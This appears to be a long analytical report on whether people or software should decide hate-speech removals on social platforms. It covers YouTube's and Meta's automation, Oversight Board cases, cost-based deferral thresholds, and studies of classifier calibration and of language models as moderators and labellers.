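All of these figures come from YouTube, and the BBC and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported most of them. Appeals doubled and removals roughly doubled, so users were about as likely to appeal as before. But they won a larger share of their appeals, which suggests that a larger share of the removals were mistakes.

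Users are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the success rate among the 3% who appealed doesn't show that half of all removals were mistakes. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes for most videos it removed without human review. Users who lost a video but received no strike had less reason to appeal, which may have left a higher proportion of strong cases among the appeals.

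The shortage of reviewers does not fully explain the rise in removals and mistakes either. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. It might have made fewer mistakes if it had kept its old thresholds and simply removed whatever passed them. People stuck at home may also have uploaded different videos. The first quarter of 2020 was also an unusually low starting point. Neowin (2020) reported that YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the increase over a full year was about 27%.

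The episode is weak evidence about hate speech in particular. Child safety, spam and nudity accounted for about three quarters of the removals, based on figures in Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). In *My mid-year update to the YouTube community*, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, reported that over 100,000 videos were removed for hate and harassment in the first quarter of 2020, or roughly 2% of that quarter's total. The 50% success rate covers appeals over every kind of violation. Hate speech depends on context more than spam does, so its error rate could have been higher, but the overall figures can't confirm this.

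### Removals that people reversed

An Oversight Board case shows in more detail how automatic removal goes wrong. An Instagram post showed part of an interview with Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West, followed by a reporter who condemned Ye's comments and described a family link to Holocaust victims. Meta removed the post as hate speech. The Forward reported that the company's detection system had not recognised the criticism. Meta reversed the decision after the Board took up the case. The Board's *Responding to antisemitism* (2024) warned that such mistakes can suppress speech that responds to hate.

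An appeal gives the user little protection if it goes back to the same classifier. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision describes an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, posted after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza in November 2023. After the Hamas attacks of October 7, Meta had lowered the score at which its classifiers removed violent content, and a classifier removed the video. When the user appealed, Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because of the classifier's high confidence score. Only after the Board selected the case did Meta conclude that it should have left the video up, and restore it behind a warning screen. The classifier removed the video under the rule on graphic violence, but Meta had lowered its thresholds for hate speech at the same time.

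The Board chooses its cases for their importance, so they can't show how common these errors are, but one earlier case did lead to a measurement. Meta's nudity classifier had removed a breast cancer awareness post despite the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta then improved how its software recognised such context. The Oversight Board says that over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. The software only had to detect that a post might be an exception, and a person could then decide.

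The same paper describes a case in which a human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images. Meta's software then removed matching copies across the platform without a person looking at each post. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board intervened. Requiring a person to decide every removal would have given Meta many more chances to notice the error, but reviewers would have had to look at the same picture over and over.

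Too little human review can also leave hate online. In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a cartoon meme that cast doubt on the murder of six million Jews, and Meta banned Holocaust denial the following month. Users reported the post six times, and Meta's automated systems handled four of those reports. They either found no violation or closed the report under a pandemic policy meant to reduce reviewers' workload. That policy was still in force in May 2023, when Meta also closed a user's appeal under it, according to the Oversight Board. Human reviewers handled the other two reports and decided that the post broke no rules.

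## The case for sending only doubtful posts to people

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023. To see every post, each reviewer would have to read four million a month, or about seven a second over 160 working hours.

Under deferral, the classifier passes some posts to a person instead of deciding them itself. Supporters argue that reviewers should spend their time where they are most likely to change the outcome. If a post is almost certainly hateful, a reviewer will almost always confirm its removal, and could have spent that time on a post the classifier was about to get wrong. The drawback is that software removes some posts without human review.

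### The deferral rule

To decide which posts to send to reviewers, a platform needs the probability p that each post is hateful and a number, called a loss, for how bad each kind of mistake is. Removing a post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a false positive. Keeping the post has an expected loss of p times the loss from a false negative. Review has a fixed loss, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. The platform chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

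Suppose a false positive costs 5, a false negative costs 10 and a review costs 1. Only the ratios between these numbers matter.

| Probability that the post is hateful | Cost of removing | Cost of keeping | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.5 | 1 | Keep |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | Review |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | Review |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | Remove |

If p is the probability that a post is hate speech, keeping the post is cheaper than review when 10p is less than 1, or p is below 0.1. Removing it is cheaper than review when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 0.8. Reviewers should therefore see every post with p between 0.1 and 0.8. In general, the lower threshold is the cost of review divided by the cost of a false negative, and the upper threshold is 1 minus the cost of review divided by the cost of a false positive.

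If a false positive cost 50 instead of 5, the upper threshold would rise to 0.98. People who want a person to decide every removal in effect treat a wrongful removal as so harmful that only certainty would justify removing a post automatically. If review cost more than about 3.3, it would never be worthwhile, and the software should remove every post with a probability above one third.

The rule doesn't necessarily lead to many automatic removals. In most of the HateDay samples, between 14% and 28% of the tweets in the top-scoring 1% were hateful, which is within the range for review. Among the next 9% of tweets, only about 4% were hateful, which is below that range. Going by these averages, the platform would send the top 1% to reviewers, leave the rest online and remove very little automatically. With such a weak classifier, deferral is much like having a person decide every removal, provided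 that the platform knows how weak the classifier is.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If they misjudge 10% of both harmless and hateful posts, the cost of review must include the expected cost of those mistakes. Review then costs 1 + 0.1 × 5(1 − p) + 0.1 × 10p, or 1.5 + 0.5p, so a narrower range of posts is worth reviewing.

| Reviewers' error rate | Review when p is between |
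|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 and 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.16 and 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.29 and 0.38 |
| 35% or more | Never |

Reviewers' error rates also vary from post to post. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and software, describes how to account for this. Engineers compare people's past decisions with the correct labels, then train the system to minimise the combined loss from the software's errors on posts it decides itself and people's errors on posts it sends to them. According to the survey, people will probably do better on satire, for example, because they understand context and implied meanings. Such a system could also learn to decide a doubtful post itself if reviewers tended to do even worse on similar posts.

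An error rate of 30% is plausible for posts such as those containing reclaimed slurs, on which annotators barely agreed. If the correct label is in dispute, review replaces the classifier's label with one reviewer's opinion.

### What the mistakes cost users

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure the costs by asking social media users. Participants saw 40 tweets, half of them hateful. A fictional platform had labelled each tweet correctly, labelled it incorrectly or left it to a human moderator. In the main version of the survey, 68 people rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each of the platform's decisions, using any number they liked. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −100 to 100.

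| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Harmless post correctly identified | 36.32 |
| Hateful post correctly identified | 18.15 |
| Decision left to a moderator | −4.82 |
| Harmless post wrongly labelled hateful | −16.69 |
| Hateful post missed | −28.08 |

Participants minded a missed hateful post more than a harmless one wrongly labelled as hateful. The paper's discussion says the reverse, which its figures don't support, and compares the result to the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

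If the three negative values are treated as losses, the lower threshold is 4.82 / 28.08, or 0.17, and the upper one is 1 − 4.82 / 16.69, or 0.71. This range is somewhat narrower than the one in the made-up example.

The result changes if correct decisions count as well. Lammerts and colleagues tried this with three classifiers on two datasets, and in five of the six cases the best policy was to accept every decision the software made. However, their formula gives credit for the software's correct decisions without giving the same credit for a reviewer's. If a correct decision is worth the same whoever makes it, wrongly removing a harmless post turns a value of 36.32 into −16.69, a loss of 53.01, while missing a hateful post loses 46.23. Wrongful removal becomes the worse mistake, and reviewers should see every post scoring between 0.10 and 0.91. The same survey can therefore justify no review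 or a great deal of it, depending on how much credit reviewers' correct decisions receive.

When the researchers set the value of correct decisions to zero, the best policy sent people between 20% and 32% of posts from the source the classifiers had been trained on. It sent them at least 98% of tweets from a different source. The classifiers were old and small, but the gap shows that sending only doubtful posts to people can save very little when the posts differ from a classifier's training data.

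The value for deferral is the least reliable of the five, since participants disagreed about those decisions more than they would have by chance. They were also judging other people's posts, and someone whose own account was at risk would presumably rate a false positive as worse.

### Reviewing the least certain posts

A platform may not have enough reviewers to read every post in the range. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to choose which posts to review and tested it on toxic comments, a broader category than hate speech. The usual method sends reviewers the comments with the highest scores. Theirs ranks comments by p(1 − p), where p is the score, so comments with scores closest to 0.5 come first. A comment with a score of 0.5 gets 0.25, while one with a score of 0.95 gets about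 0.05.

They also proposed measures of how well the classifier and reviewers perform together. One of these, review efficiency, is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. If reviewers are always right, overall accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy plus the share of comments reviewed times review efficiency. For example, if a classifier is right about 92% of comments, and reviewers read 5% of all comments and find 40% of those wrongly labelled, overall accuracy rises by two points to 94%. Because accuracy can be high even when a classifier flags almost nothing, they preferred a version of AUC calculated with the same help from reviewers.

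In one study, researchers trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. Simulated reviewers, who were always right, read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. Reviewing the least certain comments instead of the highest-scoring ones consistently raised the combined AUC of classifier and reviewers by about 0.01, and increased review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, this change in which comments were reviewed helped more than any change to the classifier did.

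With larger queues, though, reviewing the highest-scoring comments caught more errors per review than reviewing the doubtful ones. This happened at a smaller queue size on the news sites, where about 2.5% of comments were toxic, than on Wikipedia, where almost 10% were. Hate made up only 0.29% of tweets in the 2026 audit, so on a platform like Twitter, reviewing doubtful posts might lose its advantage at an even smaller queue size.

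The experiment doesn't settle whether a person should decide every removal, because in both versions of the simulation the classifier decided the posts that reviewers didn't read. If only a person can remove a post, reviewers who read just the doubtful ones will leave the most obvious hate online. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that a platform with this rule could send reviewers a mixture of high-scoring and doubtful posts.

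Ranking by p(1 − p) also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally costly. With costs of 5 and 10, a review saves the most when p is one third, so a platform with few reviewers should start there instead of at 0.5. The formula also doesn't distinguish between two reasons for doubt. A classifier's score may be uncertain because a new slang word was missing from its training data, in which case a reviewer's answer can be used to improve the classifier. Or the score may be uncertain because annotators disagreed about similar comments, in which case another answer may only add one more vote.

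### When the queue grows

The rule uses a fixed cost for review, but the cost rises when many posts are waiting, because the delay is longer. If a backlog raised the cost from 1 to 2 in the example, the range worth reviewing would narrow from 0.1–0.8 to 0.2–0.6.

Lykouris and Weng therefore object to fixed thresholds. Their method estimates how much harm the software's decision on a post is likely to do, and compares this with the delay that sending the post to review would cause, based on how many similar posts are waiting. At busy times, only the posts with the most at stake go to reviewers, who get others too when the queue is short. In simulations, this did substantially better than methods that ignored congestion, although the model again assumed that reviewers always judge posts correctly.

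The number of people who have seen a post can also affect whether it goes to review. *QUEST* (2021) describes a review-queue simulator that includes this as one of its conditions.

### Learning from the answers

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method called CARE, for "calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation". The platform chooses the share of final decisions it will allow to be wrong, such as 5%, instead of starting with costs. CARE is designed to meet that target with as few reviews as possible.

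CARE first corrects the classifier's score using people's past decisions on similar posts. If the classifier has repeatedly scored a certain kind of post too high, CARE lowers the scores of new posts of that kind. It then calculates how confident the corrected score must be for the software to decide alone. To do so, it trains several versions of the correction, each without some of the past decisions, and checks how confidently each version gets the omitted decisions wrong. The required confidence is higher where the versions disagree or make confident mistakes. A post that falls short of it goes to a person, whose decision is final and also helps to correct later scores.

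The researchers tested CARE on HateBench, a collection of texts written by language models and labelled by people. The table shows the results for eight classifiers at a 5% target. The last column gives the results for a simpler method that sets a confidence threshold from a sample of human answers but doesn't correct the classifier.

| Classifier | Error rate on its own | Sent to people by CARE | Sent to people by the simpler method |
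|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 14.5% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| Moderation | 15.3% | 15.6% | 35.7% |
| LFTW | 18.6% | 24.2% | 52.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 21.5% | 54.0% |
| Detoxify Original | 34.1% | 27.7% | 64.0% |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 34.5% | 24.3% | 70.6% |
| HSBERT | 39.4% | 29.3% | 60.6% |
| BERTHateXplain | 44.7% | 30.2% | 68.8% |

The average error rate after review was between 3.7% and 5.3%. The worst classifier made about three times as many errors as the best one, but needed less than twice as many reviews as the classifier that needed the fewest, because CARE learns to replace many of a bad classifier's decisions. By the end, all eight corrected classifiers had error rates between 10.8% and 14.6% before any review. CARE also sent fewer texts to people over time. With Perspective, it sent 41.4% of the first 500 texts to a person and 16.8% of the last 500.

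These results are hard to apply to a real platform. The experiment on HateBench used the dataset's own labels as the human answers, and counted them as correct by definition. A target for the overall error rate is also little use when hate is rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, a program that never flags anything is wrong 0.29% of the time, and would meet a 5% target without any human review. A platform would need separate targets for the share of removals that are wrong and the share of hate that it misses, and the experiment didn't test these.

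### Confident mistakes

Deferral protects a user only if the classifier's score indicates uncertainty. If the classifier gives a harmless post a 0.95 probability of being hate speech, the rule in the example removes it without review. Without a reviewer's label to correct it, the classifier will probably make the same mistake again. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that this could happen with reclaimed words and counterspeech. Classifiers trained on labels from language models may make the problem worse because they make more confident errors.

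Large language models can be overconfident too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven datasets covering hate speech and other harmful content, and all six were more confident than their accuracy justified. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones, so its confidence was least reliable for the people whom deferral is supposed to protect.

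A simple correction called temperature scaling, which moves all of a model's scores towards 0.5 or away from it, made the gap between confidence and accuracy about three to six times smaller. This could lower a harmless post's score from 0.95 to 0.7 and so send it to a reviewer. But it doesn't change how posts rank by confidence, so if reviewers have time for only a fixed number of posts and start with the least certain, they will read the same ones as before.

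Reviewing the least certain items reduced errors among the rest for every model. The size of the reduction depended on how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The models were small and newer ones are more accurate, but some newer ones give users less information. OpenAI, for example, doesn't provide the probabilities behind GPT-5.4 mini's answers, so a platform would have to prompt the model to state its confidence. For the models that Hu could check, stated confidence was closer to real accuracy than the underlying probabilities were, though the ten-point scale was coarse.

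Average accuracy can also improve without improving for every group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, let classifiers skip the cases they were least confident about and measured accuracy on the rest. One of their five datasets was Civil Comments, which they divided by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity. As the classifier skipped more comments, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy on the group where it had done worst sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On a dataset of celebrity photos, accuracy for the worst-off group fell steadily as the classifier skipped more photos, so its more confident decisions about that group were more likely to be wrong.

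This happened because the worst-off groups had a disproportionate number of confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier acting alone would wrongly remove 100 harmless posts by each of two groups. In the first group, 80 of the posts have scores below 0.8, so reviewers see them and keep them up. In the second, whose members often use slurs about themselves, only 20 do. Deferral helps both groups, but the first now loses 20 posts and the second loses 80. The posts mixing Tamil and English showed a similar pattern, with more reviews but also more wrongful flags.

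Jones and colleagues found that the disparity between groups shrank considerably when classifiers were trained to do well on whichever group they were worst at. Skipping uncertain cases then helped the worst-off groups too. This training requires data that identify the groups, which a platform may not have for dialects or reclaimed slurs.

Another remedy is to send reviewers some posts that the classifier has labelled with high confidence. Lykouris and Weng propose keeping one place in the queue for a post whose label would improve the classifier's decisions on later ones. A platform could also have people check a random 1% of automatic removals. That would show how often the classifier was wrong despite high confidence, but 99% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed would still have to appeal. An appeal may not help them if, as in the Al-Shifa case, software rejects it because of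 the same high score.

### Choosing in advance where to trust the classifier

Moderators can also decide where a classifier is reliable, instead of relying on its confidence scores. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had 240 crowdworkers do this by choosing keywords. The system reported a comment if it contained one of the keywords and the classifier predicted that it was toxic. It ignored the classifier's predictions for all other comments.

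Some participants worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the classifier's training data, and others with Reddit comments, which didn't. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which report every comment that contains a given word. Adding the participants' rules made the classifier more precise on both sites. The combination also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the classifier was too weak. Even with a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the Reddit comments it flagged were toxic. When the researchers tried a version of the classifier on a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to turn it off because it produced so many false positives.

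Precision was the main aim, so the study gives little evidence of how much hate such a system would miss. The participants were also paid for rules that caught many toxic comments, and they most often chose slurs and insults, which classifiers already flag too readily. The classifier wrongly flagged a Reddit comment by a Pakistani gamer complaining about a ban for using a slur for Pakistanis. A rule to accept the classifier's decision on that slur would have reported the comment. Moderators who knew their community could instead list the words on which the software must never act alone, but the experiment didn't test that.

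## The case for software deciding and people supervising

Deferral sends doubtful posts to people on the assumption that people judge them better. Supporters of a third arrangement think that large language models now judge many of these posts at least as well as reviewers do, and that software should therefore make most of the decisions. People would write the rules, test the systems and hear the most serious appeals.

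Meta makes the fullest case for letting software decide while people supervise. Older classifiers learn only from labelled examples, but a language model can also be given the written rule as an instruction, so a platform can change the rule without collecting new labels. Meta expects its new systems to apply its rules more consistently than it does now, respond faster to events, and recognise more slang and coded language. They could also take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, which can harm the people who do them. According to Meta (2026), the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the company previously covered about 80 languages.

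Language coverage may be the best of these arguments, because a promise of human review does little for someone who posts in a language no reviewer reads. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, agree that the new systems could improve moderation in such languages and reduce wrongful removals. They add that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

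Consistency is a more doubtful benefit for users. Suppose 1,000 people each write ten similar harmless posts quoting a slur, and every post is checked. If reviewers wrongly remove 10% of them at random, each person loses one post on average, and only one or two people lose five or more. A perfectly consistent model with the same error rate might remove all ten posts by 100 people and none by the other 900. Under Facebook's penalties, those 100 people would each get a 30-day ban. In practice the difference would be smaller, because reviewers make some of the same mistakes and models vary somewhat.

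Those 100 people would need a good appeal system. They could still appeal, but Meta doesn't promise in its announcement that a person will review appeals against anything less than losing an account.

### Meta's changes since 2025

Meta at first cut back its use of software. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was making too many mistakes. Meta admitted that 10% to 20% of its daily removals might be wrong, according to FIRE, a US free speech organisation. Meta said it would use its filters only for illegal content and severe violations, and would wait for a user to report lesser ones. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Zuckerberg as saying the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". The company also promised more staff to review appeals, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation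 (EFF).

Meta narrowed its hate-speech rule on the same day. Schneider (2025) notes in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the new version explicitly allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Hate-speech error rates from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) raised that figure to more than 75%. But Meta was also removing much less. In early 2025 it acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Social Media Today objected that a company removing less will naturally make fewer mistakes. If it removes half as many posts with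 the same precision, its wrongful removals also fall by half.

Precision avoids this problem because it is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first precision figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The earlier admission implies a precision of 80% to 90%. The improvement was therefore probably much smaller than a 75% fall in mistakes suggests, although that figure covers only the United States.

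The change may also have left more hate online. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments aimed at lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change. Meta reported that the prevalence of violating content stayed largely the same in most areas. Both can be true, since comments to lawmakers are a tiny part of what people post. Political events may also explain some of the rise.

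Meta has given language models more moderation work. By May 2025 it was reporting that they had begun to outperform people "for select policy areas", and was using them to remove posts from the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules, according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). In March 2026 it announced a gradual move to AI-first enforcement, saying it would switch only where a model had consistently outperformed its existing systems. It also said it would rely less on outside firms, which Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) says have included Accenture.

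In June the Financial Times reported that Meta had already replaced about half of all human review requests with language models, and planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, includes an expected saving of billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason. Review requests are posts that would otherwise have gone to a person, so the software is taking over the cases that deferral reserves for people. The published summaries don't specify how many of the requests concern hate speech.

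Reviewers still influence these decisions indirectly, because Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models will need new human decisions as slang changes, and a company with fewer reviewers produces fewer of those decisions.

Other companies are moving in the same direction, according to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which doesn't name them. TikTok's 2026 filing in California still lists hate speech among the subjects that need a human moderator.

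### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

As its main evidence, Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. The published statement doesn't define "mistake", though the definition matters a great deal to innocent users.

In the earlier example of a million posts, reviewers checked 12,581 flagged posts and misjudged 10% of them. The table applies Meta's percentages to those posts twice, once counting only wrongful removals as mistakes and once also counting hateful posts that the system clears.

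| | Reviewers | Software, if only wrongful removals count | Software, if cleared hate counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 2,349 | 2,584 | 2,584 |
| Hateful posts cleared | 261 | 26 | 26 |
| Harmless posts removed | 997 | 867 | 1,068 |

If hateful posts that were wrongly cleared count as mistakes, the total falls from 1,258 to 1,094, but the software removes more harmless posts than the reviewers did. Meta's wording seems closer to the first definition, which excludes wrongly cleared posts. Under that definition, about 130 more harmless posts stay up. Under either definition, the software still removes most of the harmless posts that reviewers would have removed.

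The comparison also depends on who the humans were. Meta says it compares its models with its most experienced reviewers before using them, but the 13% figure refers only to "humans". Beating a specialist who has time to look up the context would be more impressive than beating a contractor with a long queue. It is unclear which model Meta tested. According to The Decoder, the company had been using Google's Gemini and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and a result for one might not hold for the other.

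Neither percentage is specific to hate speech, and nor are the more detailed results Meta published in March. A system for detecting sexual solicitation found twice as many violations as review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Another reduced user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, and a third stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details. These results are impressive, but they are for problems where software can often check a fact, such as whether a web address is genuine or an account really belongs to a celebrity. Software has no such check for whether someone who repeats a slur is endorsing it.

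Meta's precision figures are better evidence for its position. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, rose on Instagram from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by the middle of 2026, and stayed at about 91% on Facebook. The share of removals that were wrong therefore didn't rise while language models were replacing reviewers. People produce these figures by checking samples of removed content. Sometimes two people check the same item and a third settles any disagreement, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025).

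However, these figures combine decisions under every policy, whether made by people or software. If hate speech made up 2% of removals and the precision of those removals fell from 85% to 60%, overall precision would fall by only half a percentage point. Meta's page on hateful conduct covers how much content the company removed, how much users appealed and how much it restored, but not precision.

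Software can also fail everywhere at once. A bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta has also started using AI to help measure how much violating content remains online, according to the same report. If the model used for measurement misses the same hate speech as the model used for enforcement, the figures will not include it.

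### What employees report

However, some Meta employees who work with the new systems told the Guardian in November 2026 that the software often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their accounts. Employees said that some remaining teams have half or two thirds of their former staff. One tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

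The employees also said that users now find it harder to get wrongful decisions corrected, even if they know someone at the company. The complaint is serious because the arrangement relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts reached the teams that deal with hate speech and other abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

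Meta replied to the Guardian with the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal. It also said claims that it enforces its rules according to political affiliation or advocacy were "baseless". Meta also rejected claims insiders had made to the Financial Times in June that its models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that it had too few measures of their performance.

The employees gave no error rates and have reason to resent the software, since their colleagues are losing their jobs. But their accounts don't necessarily contradict Meta's average. Suppose 80% of decisions concern English posts, and the software cuts the error rate on them from 10% to 7.5%. It could raise the error rate in every other language from 10% to 13.5% and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. The 98% figure doesn't rule this out, because software can process a language and still misjudge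 posts in it.

### How well models apply a written rule

Outside researchers can't test Meta's system, but they have tested other current models. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, October 2026) presents HATEDECIDE, an evaluation on four English datasets. It focuses on structured decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and return one answer along with a score for every answer on the list. It compares these with two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol.

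The table shows the results for four of the models. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts, and a perfect score is 1. Annotators wrote the texts in Dynamic to fool classifiers. MHS consists of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The researchers measured time and cost on HateCheck.

| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Jev | Laya |
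|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.897 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.655 |
| MHS | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.695 |
| HateXplain | 0.776 | 0.677 | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| HateCheck | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.701 |
| Median time per text | 1.43 seconds | 0.84 seconds | 0.34 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Cost per 1,000 texts | $1.18 | $0.12 | $0.03 | not priced |

The claim about speed is easy to support. At these prices, GPT-6 Sol could check all 12,581 flagged posts in the earlier example for about $15, though checking longer posts and conversation threads would cost more.

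Accuracy is less settled. On HateXplain, Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it labelled hateful actually were, and it wrongly flagged about 44% of the posts that weren't hateful. Sol caught 78% of the hateful posts with a precision of 64%, and wrongly flagged about 20% of the rest. Many of the mistakes probably involve rude posts that attack no protected group, since Sol labelled 42% of the merely offensive posts as hate when it could also choose "offensive" or "normal". These rates would be lower on ordinary posts, but GPT-5.1's low precision on a representative sample of tweets suggests that the problem also occurs outside difficult datasets.

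HATEDECIDE also tested whether models follow the definition of hate speech they are given. It ran the six decision-model configurations and a model built for applying written policies on each dataset, with and without that dataset's definition. For the decision models, adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the answers. Out of 28 comparisons, agreement with the annotators clearly improved in eight, clearly fell in eight and did not clearly change in the other 12. In one case, the definition corrected 7% of the answers and made 14% wrong.

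This should concern any platform that plans to change its policy by editing a prompt, but it doesn't refute Meta's claim. The test left out Luna and Sol, which may follow instructions better. The labels are also an imperfect check, because annotators don't always apply their own definition. When they don't, a model that follows the definition is marked wrong.

When Paschalides and colleagues sent Sol, a stronger model, the texts that Laya was least confident about, macro-F1 rose on all three datasets they tried. This is deferral with a model in place of the human reviewer. A platform could add this step before human review, but the researchers warn against using the models' answers as a substitute for human review and appeal.

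### Models as a source of training labels

A platform can also use a large model to label training data for a smaller and cheaper classifier. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues compared labels from people and models for this purpose. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and kept 25,974 about immigration. The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy, a distinction close to Meta's between attacking people and attacking ideas.

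Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the comments. The researchers trained some classifiers on 3,800 of these and kept the other 1,200, which each had several votes, for checking and testing. They trained others on labels from GPT-5.2 or from Qwen3.5, an openly available model. The ranges in the table cover four types of classifier.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 3,800 | 24,774 | about 24,700 |
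| Cost of labels | $316 | $28 | ran on the researchers' hardware |
| Macro-F1 | 0.725–0.740 | 0.718–0.771 | 0.724–0.748 |
| False positives per false negative | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Share of errors made with over 90% confidence | 2–14% | 11–30% | 21–39% |

Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels than on human labels, and GPT-5.2's labels cost less than a tenth as much. These classifiers wrongly flagged about as many comments, or slightly fewer. Part of the gain came from GPT-5.2 supplying more labels, but it roughly matched or beat the crowdworkers even with 3,800 labels.

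The last row matters most to a wrongly labelled user because deferral doesn't send confident mistakes to reviewers. These mistakes made up a larger share of the errors when a model had supplied the labels. A platform that replaces its annotators with a model can therefore weaken its human review even if the review process stays the same.

The models' mistakes also clustered by subject. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, so someone arguing for stricter borders could get the label for a political opinion. People agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels on the comments they also labelled.

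When asked for a single overall verdict, GPT-5.2 marked 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. When asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, the share fell to 34%, almost the same as when people judged the comments. HATEDECIDE found no such benefit for Luna or Sol, so a platform would have to test each prompt with each model.

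The study compares annotators rather than working reviewers. The crowdworkers saw only the text of a comment, without the video it responded to, and most of the training comments received only one vote. Trained reviewers with more context might have done better, but so might a model with the same context.

### A test that could settle it

Meta could settle much of this by having its reviewers and its model judge the same random sample of posts flagged for hate speech, with the same context and rule. Other people would then decide the correct answers without knowing who or what had made each decision. Meta should report results separately for posts on which these people disagreed, since a disputed answer is a poor standard for judging either the reviewers or the model. An expert who rechecked part of Hakimi and colleagues' test data agreed with 96% of the crowdworkers' unanimous labels, but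 88% of labels overall.

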